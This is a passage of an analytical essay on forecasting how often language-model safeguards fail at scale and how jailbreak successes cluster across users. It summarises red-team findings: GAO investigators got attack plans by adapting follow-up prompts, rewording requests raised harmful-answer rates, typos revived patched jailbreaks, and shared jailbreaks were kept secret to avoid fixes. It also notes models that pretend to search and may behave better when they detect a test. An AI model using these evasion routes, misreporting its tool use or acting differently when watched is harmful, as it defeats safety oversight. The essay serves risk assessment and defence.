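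Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got around them each time with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's blog post about the full report, the investigators started with prepared prompts, which failed on all four platforms. They then succeeded by adapting their follow-ups to each platform's replies. They had planned to give up after 24 working hours without a result but needed less than half that time. If this account is accurate, a test that used only the prepared prompts would have recorded refusals on all four platforms.

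Brinsa also writes that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per answer. The attempt still ended with a plan GAO considered viable. These findings can both be true because OpenAI graded each answer separately, while GAO assessed what the investigators had at the end.

Four successes out of four is strong evidence that capable people could get such plans from the chatbots of spring 2026, but the exact chance remains very uncertain. If the four tests were independent, a success rate as low as 47% would still produce four successes one time in twenty. The tests were not fully independent, because the same organisation ran them all and may have carried lessons from one to the next. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators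 tested each platform only once and did not disclose which company's platform produced which result. The four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

The tests also had no comparison group working without AI, so they cannot measure the uplift. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

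In the model by Clymer and colleagues, safeguards work by wasting an attacker's time, but GAO's investigators needed at most half a day per platform to evade them. The model counts only people who will spend more than two weeks on an attack, and few of those would give up over a 12-hour delay. Either the safeguards of spring 2026 added very little protection against such attacks, or GAO's investigators were much better at evading them than the average attacker. The published results don't show which is true, because they include no novices working alone.

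### What data would settle it

Comparing the success rates of people's first and fiftieth tries in a provider's records would be a misleading way to measure learning, because not everyone keeps trying. Those who succeed early stop, which leaves the hard requests behind and lowers the later rate, as in the Beta example. Those who give up early are probably less skilled, so their leaving raises it. The later rate could therefore stay flat while everybody was learning fast, or rise when nobody was learning.

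An experiment could avoid this by replaying people's messages. Researchers would recruit a few hundred people, from novices to security professionals, give each a randomly chosen goal and several days to pursue it, and record every message, including those of people who gave up. They would then send each person's first, tenth and fiftieth try to an unchanged copy of the model several thousand times. The share of harmful answers to each try would give its chance of success, regardless of whether it happened to succeed when first sent. If that chance rose from 0.1% on the first try to 10% on the fiftieth, the person had learned. If it stayed at 0.1%, any success was luck, and the ordinary retry curve would apply to that person.

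Giving the same people a second goal would show how much of what they learned carries over. This matters for forecasts because an actor who has broken one model's safeguards may start on the next with much of the skill they need. The red team in Clymer and colleagues' proposed method would already supply part of this data, and replaying its attempts would separate skill from luck.

Paid testers may persist longer than real attackers, or care less about succeeding. To check, researchers would need providers' records of people banned for serious misuse, with each person's accounts linked and their attempts in order. Even then, each provider's records would cover only attempts on its own models. If someone failed a hundred times on one provider's model and then succeeded on the first try on another's, the records would appear to show two different people, one who gave up and one who got lucky.

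## Whether small tests can predict rare failures at scale

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has misused it, often based on only a small test. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmful queries without a failure are still consistent with up to three million failures in a billion such queries. A test can reveal more if it also measures how close the model came to failing. Two models might both refuse all 1,000 queries, even though on some of them one model had a 5% chance of answering and the other had almost none.

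Jones and colleagues call this chance the *elicitation probability* of a query: the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. They use it to define three measures of the risk from a set of queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability in the set.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
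- *Aggregate risk*, as before, is the chance of at least one occurrence across the whole set.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of a thousand queries has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is only 1% and no query passes the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, is above 99.9%.

### A line through the ten worst queries

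A larger set of queries will probably contain a worse one, so worst-query risk tends to rise with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues try to predict how fast it rises:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, that is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
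4. Plot the logarithm of each share against its score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as one in a million for a deployment of a million queries, and turn the score found there back into a probability.

A chance of one in a million is six powers of ten below certainty, and a chance of one in 10,000 is four. If the line is straight on the double-logarithm scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the number of powers of ten by the same factor, which is two thirds in the invented example below.

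| Number of queries | Powers of ten below certainty | Chance for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.2 | 6.5% |

A test of this model with 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answers, yet the forecast is that one query in a million will produce one about 6.5% of the time. The forecast depends heavily on a few scores. If the worst of the 1,000 test queries had a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would drop from 6.5% to 0.6%.

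The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. Just as the average of many independent measurements tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of what is measured, the highest of many measurements tends towards one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of scores above a given level falls by the same factor with every equal step upwards, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

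The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores lead to the Gumbel shape, or that the ten highest of 1,000 scores are far enough out for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues support using a straight line by arguing that searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training a model for longer. Researchers have found that a model's error falls along a straight line when plotted against training on logarithmic scales. The analogy makes the method worth trying, but only comparing its predictions with real results can show whether it works.

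### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their line with a *log-normal* fit, which assumes that the scores of all the queries follow a bell curve and so relies on ordinary queries as well as the worst ones.

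Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers measured the average error in powers of ten. The table converts it into a factor.

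| Measure | Average error, line through the ten worst | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 times | 250 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 20 times | 330 times |

The line is clearly the better method, but an average error of a factor of 50 is large. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who sees only one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

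Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the aggregate risk from up to 500,000 queries. They found that this risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. A developer who looked only for a jailbreak that works reliably would miss this risk.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would write one exact harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate that from the model's word probabilities without generating any answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they therefore generated hundreds of answers per query and checked each for a keyword. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst query among up to 10,000 were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three when they used the highest chance seen in the test as the forecast.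 This is encouraging, although an answer can contain the right keyword and still be useless.

The deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. ChatGPT receives an estimated 4.4 billion messages a day, over four million times as many as 1,000 test queries. Jones and colleagues argue that predicting at this scale requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the extrapolated line becomes more than twice as long, spanning 6.6 powers of ten instead of about three, and any error in its slope makes the prediction less accurate the further the line extends.

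### Measuring the chance for a single query

Forecasts like these need an elicitation probability for each test query, which takes many samples to measure when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues show how often a model that refuses a request still has a small chance of complying. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first generated an answer by choosing the model's most likely word at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

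| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The researchers tested small models without the filters, monitoring and account bans that a company may put around a commercial model, so the percentages are a poor guide to services such as ChatGPT. They do show that a model's most likely answer is little help in predicting its rare ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B both look safe in the first column, but their percentages differ widely after 10,000 answers.

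Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up over 10,000 answers just as they do in tests of retries. But if its error rate was the same for all five models, Olmo's 17.9% means that rate was at most about one in 50,000. Mistakes that rare could not explain Llama's 74.0%.

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to avoid generating 10,000 answers to every request. They generate answers from an unsafe copy of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for how much less often the original misbehaves.

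Suppose a query has two possible harmful answers, A and B. The original model gives A with a chance of 8 in 100,000 and B with a chance of 2 in 100,000, so its total chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000. A hundred answers from the original would have a 99% chance of containing neither. The unsafe copy gives each of them 20% of the time, so a hundred of its answers contain about 20 of each. Each harmful answer then counts as the original's chance of giving it divided by the copy's chance, which is 0.00008 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0004 for A and 0.00002 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0001 for B. The total is 20 × 0.0004 + 20 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Dividing by the hundred answers gives 0.0001, which matches the original's total chance of 1 in 10,000.

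Angell and colleagues make the unsafe copy by altering the model's internal activity as it runs. They compare the average activity on harmful and harmless requests, treat the difference as a signal to refuse, and partly remove it. The copy must stay fairly close to the original, because if it gives harmful answers in words the original would almost never use, most of those answers get almost no weight and the result depends on a few that happen to get more. The researchers therefore blend the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the opening words.

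This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, when 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time. Some of the estimates are far smaller, including one of about five in a trillion. The only check was against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, so estimates that small are unconfirmed.

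Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that avoids the unsafe copy in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They have the original model write many answers at once and pause it at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, copy some answers in the likelier groups and drop some from the crowded ones. They then adjust the answers' weights so that copying and dropping don't change any group's total weight. In one test, a tiny story-writing model had a one-in-80,000 chance of producing a toxic story. Over 40 runs, the average estimate from their best version was within 1% of the reference value, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. Estimates from single runs still varied by more than the probability being estimated, and the new method was only about twice as efficient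 as ordinary sampling.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of harm changes after a test. They widened the definition of a toxic story until the true chance of one was nearly seven times higher, then re-used the answers they already had. The estimate from the unsafe copy was 58% too low, while most versions of the new method were off by no more than about 2%. An unsafe copy built to produce one kind of harm seldom produces others, so a developer who later adds a new kind of misuse to its rules may have to run the whole test again.

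Both methods need access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only the models' answers to estimate rare behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the behaviour was heavy use of computing resources, not harmful help, and they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built with another model. Behaviour that has a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution may have quite a different chance under the prompts that people send.

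### The same request in other words

Importance sampling estimates the chance of a harmful answer to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to get round any safeguards, and found that rewording a request could change that chance by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most harmful paraphrase.

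For 100 of the requests, each model generated 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

An attacker would not know which paraphrase was the weak one, but could try all 25 a hundred times each. By these figures, those 2,500 tries would get Llama-3.1-8B to answer at least 61% of the requests. Repeating the original wording 10,000 times would get 74%, with four times as many tries. Rewording may therefore help an attacker as much as persistence does, and testing only one wording per request will miss most of that gain.

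Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk from new queries. If a share F of test queries have an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of test queries have more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will also exceed 10%. They checked this method by randomly splitting their 7,725 paraphrases, using 30% as test queries and the other 70% to stand in for deployment, and the forecasts were close.

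This was an easy test. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and because the split was random, practically every request had paraphrases in both, so the forecast almost never had to cover a request missing from the test set. Unlike Jones and colleagues, they did not extrapolate beyond the worst query they had tested, so their formula puts the risk above that level at zero.

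### Kinds of query that the test leaves out

Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same pool. They acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the two differ or when attackers adapt to the model. In their experiments, a single model wrote all the queries for a given substance from the same instructions, so the queries were probably much more alike than real users' queries are.

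In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the line method on prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that were labeled toxic in the dataset. They measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment of another 2,050 prompts. They chose that example to show a large error, but the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test.

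They trace such errors to several causes. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. The line may also bend in either direction beyond the range of the test. For misuse, the most worrying cause is a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test misses. If one prompt in a hundred million is like this, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. No method can forecast the scores of these rare prompts from those of common ones when the common scores carry little information about them.

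Jailbreaks fit this description well. A hundred thousand plain requests for a dangerous recipe may lie on a straight line, but a single new trick that disables the model's refusals would lie far above it.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment's worst failures from the test. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But they trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. They also needed examples of the dangerous inputs to train on, so the method is unlikely to help much against a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet.

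### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing service can make its test resemble deployment by using its customers' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how well the test predicted the model's behaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

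OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, the simulation was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

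For GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real computer systems, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

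Replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of ordinary test conversations. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a customer, and statistical analysis of the test results would not correct for that.

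These errors are much smaller than those of Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier because the researchers forecast behaviour common enough to count. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's estimated traffic, a failure at that rate would happen 22,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the selection. This would apply the idea behind importance sampling to queries instead of answers.

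For misuse, the useful sample is smaller still. If one query in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, as in the earlier illustration, 1.3 million conversations contain about 130 such attempts. Even if the model refused all of them, the rule of three would only show that the failure rate is below about 2%. Someone planning a crime also has good reason to use the model in one of the ways the simulation leaves out: temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that connects directly to the model, and accounts whose users don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

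When a conversation is replayed, the user's messages also stay the same. A message that an attacker wrote to get around the old model may fail on the new one. The simulation would then record a refusal, but a real attacker would read the refusal and change the next message. OpenAI therefore recommends continuing to use human testers who actively try to break the model. According to Brinsa, only adapted prompts worked in GAO's test, so a forecast based on the prepared prompts might have been accurate for a million more prompts of the same kind and still have missed the attack plans.

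## Whether users' chances are independent

The usual formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that users' outcomes are independent, so it can be wrong even with a perfect forecast of each user's chance. People may doubt that assumption for different reasons. Users differ in how dangerous they are. Their chances may also all depend on a fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether a universal jailbreak exists. And one user's success can make the next more or less likely. Differences between users hardly affect the chance of at least one success, but a shared unknown can reduce it from 63% to 1%.

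### Users who differ but act separately

Suppose two users each have a 10% chance of success and act independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If their chances are unequal but still average 10%, with one user at 20% and the other at zero, the chance that at least one succeeds rises slightly, to 20%.

This holds for any number of users. Write p₁ to p_N for their chances of success and p̄ for the average of those chances. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the N-th root of a product of N positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. Applied to the chances of failure, it gives

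[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)]^(1/N) ≤ 1 − p̄

Raising both sides to the power N gives

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) ≤ (1 − p̄)^N

The left side is the chance that nobody succeeds when users differ, and the right side is the chance of this when every user has the average chance of success. The two sides are equal only if all users have the same chance of success. So for a fixed average, differences between users make at least one success more likely.

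The effect is tiny unless some user is quite likely to succeed. When a user's chance p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p − p²/2. Summing this over all users gives a chance of about e^(−expected count − S/2) that nobody succeeds, where S is the sum of the squared chances. S can't exceed the expected count times the largest single chance. If the expected count is one and nobody has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance, S is at most 0.001, and the chance of at least one success is between 63.21% and 63.23%.

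| Who carries an expected count of one | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | 63.2% |
| 1,000 users with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 63.2% |
| 10 users with a 10% chance | 65.1% |
| 2 users with a 50% chance | 75% |
| 1 user who is certain to succeed | 100% |

### One unknown fact that affects everyone

Now suppose a model has a million users and there is a 1% chance that a universal jailbreak will circulate this year. If it does, each user has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a given harm. If it doesn't, nobody can cause the harm. Each user's overall chance is 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million, so the expected count is one, as in the first row of the table.

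But nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year the million users produce about 100 successes. The chance of at least one success in any given year is therefore 0.01 × (1 − 0.9999^1,000,000), which is 1% to many decimal places.

| | Independent users | Shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1% |
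| Average number in a year that has any | 1.6 | 100 |

These users' outcomes are dependent because it is unknown whether the jailbreak exists. Once that is known, each user succeeds or fails independently of the others.

The general rule here is Jensen's inequality. If every user has the same chance P, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − P)^N. Plotted against P, this is a curve that sags, like a rope hanging between two posts, so a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. Averaging over two possible values of P gives a point on that straight line, and the same argument extends to any number of values. Therefore

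average of (1 − P)^N ≥ (1 − average P)^N

For a given average chance of success, uncertainty about a chance that all users share makes it more likely that nobody succeeds. The expected number of successes stays the same, so if successes come in large batches, the batches must be rare. Known differences between users have the opposite effect, making it less likely that nobody succeeds.

### Whether a spread in P lowers survival

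In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos models how long civilisations last by giving every capable person the same yearly chance P of ending civilisation. He claims that any variation in P around a given mean would lower the chance of survival, which would make his already gloomy results a best case.

Sotos is right that separate differences between people's P shorten survival, but the effect is negligible. With 3,000 capable people and an average P of one in a million per year, his formula gives a median survival of 231 years. The greatest possible spread with the same average puts all the risk on one person, who then has a 0.3% chance each year, and this shortens the median by about four months. Sotos's example is a person whose P is 1, such as somebody who learned the skills in order to end civilisation, and whose presence cuts survival to zero. That person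 would raise the average among 3,000 people to at least one in 3,000, so the comparison no longer holds the average fixed.

When everyone shares the same P but its value is uncertain, the chance of survival depends on more than the average of P. Suppose there are 180,000 capable people. If P is known to be one in a million per year, the chance of surviving ten years is 17% and the median survival time is 3.9 years. If P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million, its average is still one in a million, but the chance of surviving ten years rises to 43% and the median to 6.5 years.

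Since nobody knows P to within a factor of ten, the shared kind of spread matters far more here. Using a single best guess for the average in the formula therefore overstates the chance of early collapse. If the true P is high, however, early collapse is more likely than that guess suggests.

### When one success affects the next

Users can also influence one another directly. Someone who finds a working jailbreak may post or sell it, and news of an attack may inspire imitators. Suppose each success leads to half another success on average. Each original success then results in an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 successes, including itself. If an average of one original success occurs a year, copying doubles the expected count to two. The chance of at least one success in a year stays at 63%, because copying requires an earlier success. If each success led to more than one other on average,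 the total could keep growing until something stopped it.

Patches, bans and public alarm can make further successes less likely after the first. If the developer closed the gap as soon as the first success occurred, there could be no second, and the expected number of successes would fall from one to 0.63. The chance of at least one success would still be 63%, because anything that starts only after the first success, whether it helps attackers or defenders, does not change the chance of that first success.

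This makes it important to say what counts as a success. A harmful answer usually comes well before an attack, so a patch prompted by the answer may still prevent the attack. Developers can also respond to failed attempts. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues suspends accounts for repeated suspicious requests and pays people who report jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its model and filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. These measures could lower the chance of a first attack, if real developers can keep up that pace.

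### How jailbreaks spread

The best record of how jailbreaks spread is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year, and grouped those with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families were small, with an average of two accounts sharing each one over 42 days. The eleven largest spread more widely, with an average of 24 accounts sharing each one across seven sites or servers over 208 days.

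New prompts tended to appear first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts stayed on Discord for more than three months before appearing elsewhere, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, where the developer might notice. An attacker who wants a jailbreak to last has good reason to keep it secret, which limits how many people can use it but also delays the fix.

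One person's jailbreak can also help people who have no skill at jailbreaking. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that other cybercriminals had begun to test and pass on the method. The tool's customers all depend on the same jailbreak, so their chances of success rise while it works and would all drop if Anthropic blocked it.

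In 2023 a single jailbreak could also work on models from different companies. Shen and colleagues tested six models from several developers, and the most effective prompt for each model got answers to at least 91% of forbidden questions. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

By July 2026 the leading models differed far more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 jailbreaks that combined known tricks, 1,000 of them assembled at random and 500 by experts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of the 500 expert jailbreaks, 385 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak assembled from public tricks was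 therefore less likely to affect every provider's users at once, though an attacker could still switch to a model it worked on.

None of the 1,000 random jailbreaks was universal, but if they were a fair sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations, up to 300,000 universal ones could still exist by the rule of three. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies and are often more powerful.

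### How long they keep working

Shen and colleagues tried the same shared prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the largest families got answers to 68.5% of forbidden questions on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. OpenAI had evidently found a good defence by then, but many of these prompts had already been public for months.

The defence seems to have recognised the prompts themselves, because the November version refused even harmless sums when they were placed inside one. Changing the wording made the prompts work much better again. The most effective prompt's success rate had fallen from 99.8% to 47.7%, but putting typing errors into a tenth of its words raised it to 85.7%. Timm and colleagues describe the same pattern in 2026. They expect providers to have patched the exact text of widely shared jailbreaks, so they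 rebuild the underlying trick in new words.

A separate filter is quicker to update than the model. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained one on jailbreaks from a single month in 2023. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained a filter every week on its own past labels, the share it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts. They optimistically assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the filter. The average miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A filter that misses 0.3% of jailbreak prompts might let each jailbreak through occasionally, or let one particular jailbreak through every time. Users of the same jailbreak would all get through together only in the second case.

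There is little recent evidence on how fast companies act. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a security researcher's complaint that one of the jailbreaks of Anthropic's chatbots he described in July 2026 still worked in early December, and that the company had not answered his emails. This is one person's account of one company, but it suggests that companies can't yet be assumed to meet the goal of patching jailbreaks within 24 hours.

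How quickly a fix arrives affects the two totals very differently. In the example with a million users, suppose the 100 successes would be spread evenly over a year without a fix, and that a fix stops them completely.

| Time until the fix | Successes if the jailbreak appears | Overall expected count | Overall chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix within the year | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 240 days | 66 | 0.66 | 1% |
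| 30 days | 8 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 1 day | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.24% |

A fix within a month prevents 92% of the harm but barely changes the chance that harm occurs at least once. For attacks that take a long time to prepare, fixing the problem within a month may be much more effective than the table implies. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit.

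### A model from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. A power station may have two emergency diesel generators in case one fails. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But the same crew may have serviced both generators badly, which makes them more likely to fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the failure of several backup parts from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, such failures contribute significantly to the times when safety systems are unavailable.

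The simplest way to allow for them is the *beta-factor model*, which the textbook *Risk Assessment* describes as the method suggested in an international standard for safety equipment. It splits each part's chance of failure, Q, in two. A share β (beta) comes from causes that disable every part at once, and the rest comes from independent faults. For two parts,

chance that both fail = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

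With Q at 1% and β at 10%, the chance of a double failure is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about one in 925. A shared cause behind a tenth of the failures therefore makes a double failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

The same calculation applies to a developer that screens both requests and answers. If each filter misses 1% of harmful material and their misses are independent, only one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. The true figure could be far higher, because a jailbreak that disguises both the question and the answer, for instance by putting them in code, could make both filters fail together.

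The model needs one change for users because a jailbreak doesn't make every user an attacker, whereas a bad service may disable every generator. Here, β is the share of the expected number of successes that comes from the jailbreak. We still assume that the jailbreak, if it appears, produces about 100 successes. The expected number of successes is one in every row below.

| Share from the common cause (β) | Chance of at least one | Chance of 50 or more |
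|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | practically zero |
| 10% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

A small β barely changes the chance of at least one success, so someone who cares only about a first success can often treat users as independent. But even a β of 10% raises the chance of many successes from practically zero to one in a thousand.

When one generator fails because of a deficiency that could affect the others, NRC rules also call for analysts to raise the chance they assign to the others failing. Plant operators have often tried to avoid this by showing in tests that the remaining equipment works, but the NRC doesn't accept such tests as proof that the failures would be unrelated.

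That caution also applies to misuse. If users are independent, a first success doesn't change the chance that others will succeed. In the pure jailbreak example, a first success shows that the jailbreak exists and that about 100 more successes are likely over a full year unless somebody acts. Finding that 1,000 other users had failed would be little reassurance, because if each had a one in 10,000 chance of success with the jailbreak in circulation, all 1,000 would still fail 90% of the time.

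The comparison between AI users and generators has limits. The NRC acknowledges that its method can overestimate or underestimate the risk, even though it has decades of data on equipment failures. Unlike generators, users can also tell one another how to misuse a model.

### Which total a decision needs

For harms that simply add up, such as fraud, the expected count is still enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, because a common cause doesn't change how the expected count is summed. But the estimate has to include the rare bad year, since averaging over ten ordinary years in the jailbreak example would give zero.

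For a catastrophe, the chance of at least one occurrence matters most, and assuming independence can overstate it, by a factor of 63 in the jailbreak example. But a developer should want good evidence of a common cause before claiming the lower figure, because doing so implies that its model is perfectly safe in most years.

People who respond to attacks need to know the chance of many attacks in the same year. Suppose a national team can help six hospitals a year recover from ransomware, and the expected number of attacks is one a year. If attackers are independent, the team will face seven or more attacks in about one year out of 12,000. If a common cause accounts for a tenth of the expected number, the team will face about 100 attacks in one year out of 1,000. If a common cause accounts for the whole expected number, that will happen in one year out of 100. Insurers have the same problem,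 since a company that can easily pay one claim a year for 100 years may be unable to pay 100 claims in one year.

Even when nobody knows how attacks are related, the chance of k or more successes in a year is at most the expected number of successes divided by k. If the expected number is one, the chance of 50 or more is at most 2%, and the chance of 100 or more is at most 1%.

### Records that would show the dependence

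Statisticians usually look for clustering by dividing the variance of yearly totals by their average. For many independent users with small chances, the ratio is about 1. In the jailbreak example, it is about 100. But detecting this clustering from yearly totals of serious harm would take far too long, because there is a 74% chance of no successes in 30 years.

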